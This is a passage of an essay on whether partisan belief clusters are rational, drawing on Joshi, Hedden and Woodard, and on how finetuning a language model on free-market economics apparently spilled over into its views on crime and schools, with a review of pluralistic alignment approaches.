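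This is a good defence of partisans against the charge of irrationality, but it shouldn't make them much more confident, because the neighbour can reason about Carol in the same way. Joshi also accepts that clustering can be a rational response to one-sided evidence, and recommends looking for the other side's evidence.

Another defence, made by several philosophers including Regina Rini and Neil Levy, is that nobody has time to study every policy, so people may reasonably defer to members of their own party, who share their values. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) adds that even a person who cares only about the truth could trust fellow party members more, because they seem better informed on matters that involve values and less likely to deceive.

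Woodard, in *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, replies that people often get their values from their party. Sharing a party's values is a poor reason to trust it if the values came from the party. In research by Matthew Levendusky, people whose party and position on an issue no longer matched changed their position in 53 per cent of cases and their party in only 28 per cent.

Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, attacks Joshi's argument most directly, with a simple mathematical model. Suppose many people think independently, and each has a probability *p* of answering any question correctly. The probability of giving one particular set of *n* answers, of which *m* are correct, is

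pᵐ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

With ten questions and a *p* of 0.6, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. The chance of giving any particular set of answers with one mistake is about 0.004, and it falls with each further mistake. Very few people get all ten right, but more people give that set of answers than any other. Independent thinkers therefore form a cluster around the truth. Other clusters form when people copy an opinion leader, who is also right only 60 per cent of the time.

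In Hedden's model, someone at the centre of one of two clusters has about a 50 per cent chance of being right about everything, compared with 0.6 per cent for a randomly chosen independent thinker. Nobody in the model is anti-reliable, meaning more likely to be wrong than right, since followers are as likely as anyone else to be right on a given question.

But Hedden accepts that on issues where the clusters disagree, a person's confidence in each answer should fall from 60 to about 50 per cent unless she has other evidence. These results are compatible because her disputed answers are now either all right or all wrong. Hedden rejects Joshi's reasoning but ends up close to Joshi's advice on any single disputed issue. Hedden differs mainly in putting more weight on direct evidence, such as studies of what a minimum wage does, which can justify much greater confidence.

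Partisans' chance of being right about everything falls when other countries are included. Hedden's model has two clusters, one with Carol's views and one with the opposite views. Adding Marek, who supports free markets and liberal culture, and a traditionalist who wants a generous welfare state makes four. Only one of the four can have formed around the truth, so without other evidence each has a 25 per cent chance of being entirely right.

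Differences between countries also support Joshi's claim that the issues are orthogonal. If free-market views gave people a strong reason to defend tradition, there should be fewer countries where people with those views tend to be less traditional. The combination of views a person holds also seems to depend partly on where they live, which has little to do with whether abortion is wrong.

However, the same question can have different right answers in different places. A Pole in 1989 and an American in 2011 might both have wanted more private ownership, but they started from very different economies. Variation between countries is therefore strong evidence against a universal bundle, but weaker evidence that a particular country's bundle has no good reasons behind it. In many countries the correlations are also too weak to form clear clusters, so Joshi's challenge applies mainly to politicians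 and committed partisans.

### Predicting a view and endorsing it

A pollster who knows only that Carol opposes welfare might guess that she also opposes abortion. Guesses like this are right about 55 per cent of the time among Americans and about 47 per cent of the time in post-communist countries, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

Neither figure is evidence about whether abortion is wrong. If it were, support for free markets would count against abortion in Houston and in favour of it in Warsaw.

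A language model can make predictions of this kind or take a side. Saying what a Polish supporter of free markets probably thinks about abortion requires facts about Poles, while saying whether abortion should be legal means endorsing a view. Finetuning can turn a pattern in what people happen to believe into a recommendation. In the spillover experiments, most prompts did not ask GPT-4.1 to guess what free-market economists think about prisons, but its own answers about crime still moved to the right.

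Finetuning makes a model match the economists' answers whether those answers are true or false, so the match is no evidence that the economists are reliable. This undermines one possible defense of the shift, that if the economists are right about tax, they may be right about prisons too. Dellsén's argument for this kind of inference applies to people who have formed their own view on one issue and use it to judge whom to trust on another.

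### Views that nobody chose

A company might finetune a model to give advice on business finance. It would choose what the model recommends about debt and investment, but probably never think about the model's views on crime. Training on this kind of material shifted GPT-4.1's answers on crime and schools. The company may not notice a similar shift in its own model, because it has little reason to test a finance assistant on prison sentences.

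If the extra views follow an American pattern, they will suit some users much worse than others. A Polish traditionalist who chose a model for its support of the welfare state might find that it also favoured liberal positions on abortion. How often this would happen is uncertain. In tests that scored economic and cultural views separately, free-market finetuning changed models' cultural views much less than their economic ones.

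People with mixed views live in every country and may be the largest group affected. Many already have to choose between parties that share only half their views, and a model that bundles views the same way would give them the same choice.

Marek might trust a free-market model's advice on tax because it fits his values, and then follow its advice on immigration even though that advice doesn't fit them. Woodard describes two ways of following a politician that help explain this risk. A voter might support a $15 minimum wage because they believe Bernie Sanders's claim that it would reduce poverty without job losses. Or they might support it just because Sanders does, which can mean adopting his values as well as his factual beliefs.

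Woodard worries that when voters take their values from party leaders, elections reflect the leaders' wishes back to them. A widely used model could have a similar influence without anybody at the company intending it.

### Models for people who disagree

Researchers who work on pluralistic alignment want AI systems to serve people with different values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues describe three ways a model could do this. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable one can take on a particular perspective when asked. A distributional one gives each answer as often as a given population does.

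The Overton approach deals with spillover most directly. If a model sets out the main positions on abortion whenever someone asks about it, its training on tax should make little difference to the answer. But somebody has to decide which positions are reasonable, and finetuning could still change how sympathetically the model describes each one.

A steerable model would let Marek ask for free-market economics and liberal views on culture. He would need to describe the two separately, because a label such as "conservative" would also bring in conservative views on other issues. Even then, the model might not keep to his combination, since the views of simulated Americans are much more tightly connected than those of real Americans.

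Distributional pluralism has a different gap. Imagine two countries where half the people want more welfare and half want legal abortion. In one, everybody resembles Carol or her mirror image, and in the other, everybody resembles Marek or his. A model that gave each answer half the time would match both countries on each question, but it wouldn't show which views go together in each country.

*Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) is a later attempt to build such a system. It connects a large model to several smaller ones, each trained on text from a particular community. Developers can add another small model when a community is missing, which might help Polish traditionalists. But if the developers divide communities into left and right, they build in the assumption that economic views and views on other issues go together.

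### How much coherence to want

There is a serious objection to treating every issue separately. If a model tells a user that tariffs raise prices for shoppers, the user can reasonably expect it to apply the same reasoning to import quotas. Developers also rely on training to carry over to new situations, because they can't write an example for every one. They want a model trained to be honest about medicine to be honest about money too, and a method that blocked all spillover would prevent that.

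Hedden's definition of orthogonal issues offers a way to decide which links to keep. Two claims are orthogonal if, given the evidence that bears directly on them, learning that one is true doesn't change how likely the other is. Evidence that tariffs raise prices also bears on quotas, but evidence about the best tax base has almost no bearing on how long a burglar should spend in prison. By this standard, free-market finetuning could reasonably change a model's answers on trade and regulation, and perhaps on school choice, but not on sentencing.

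Carol would reply that personal responsibility connects views on tax with views on sentencing. A developer who agreed with her could openly train a model on that principle, so that users could see and dispute it. The economics answers in the spillover experiments were meant to leave out such moral language. Marek could accept their case for low taxes without wanting anyone to spend longer in prison.
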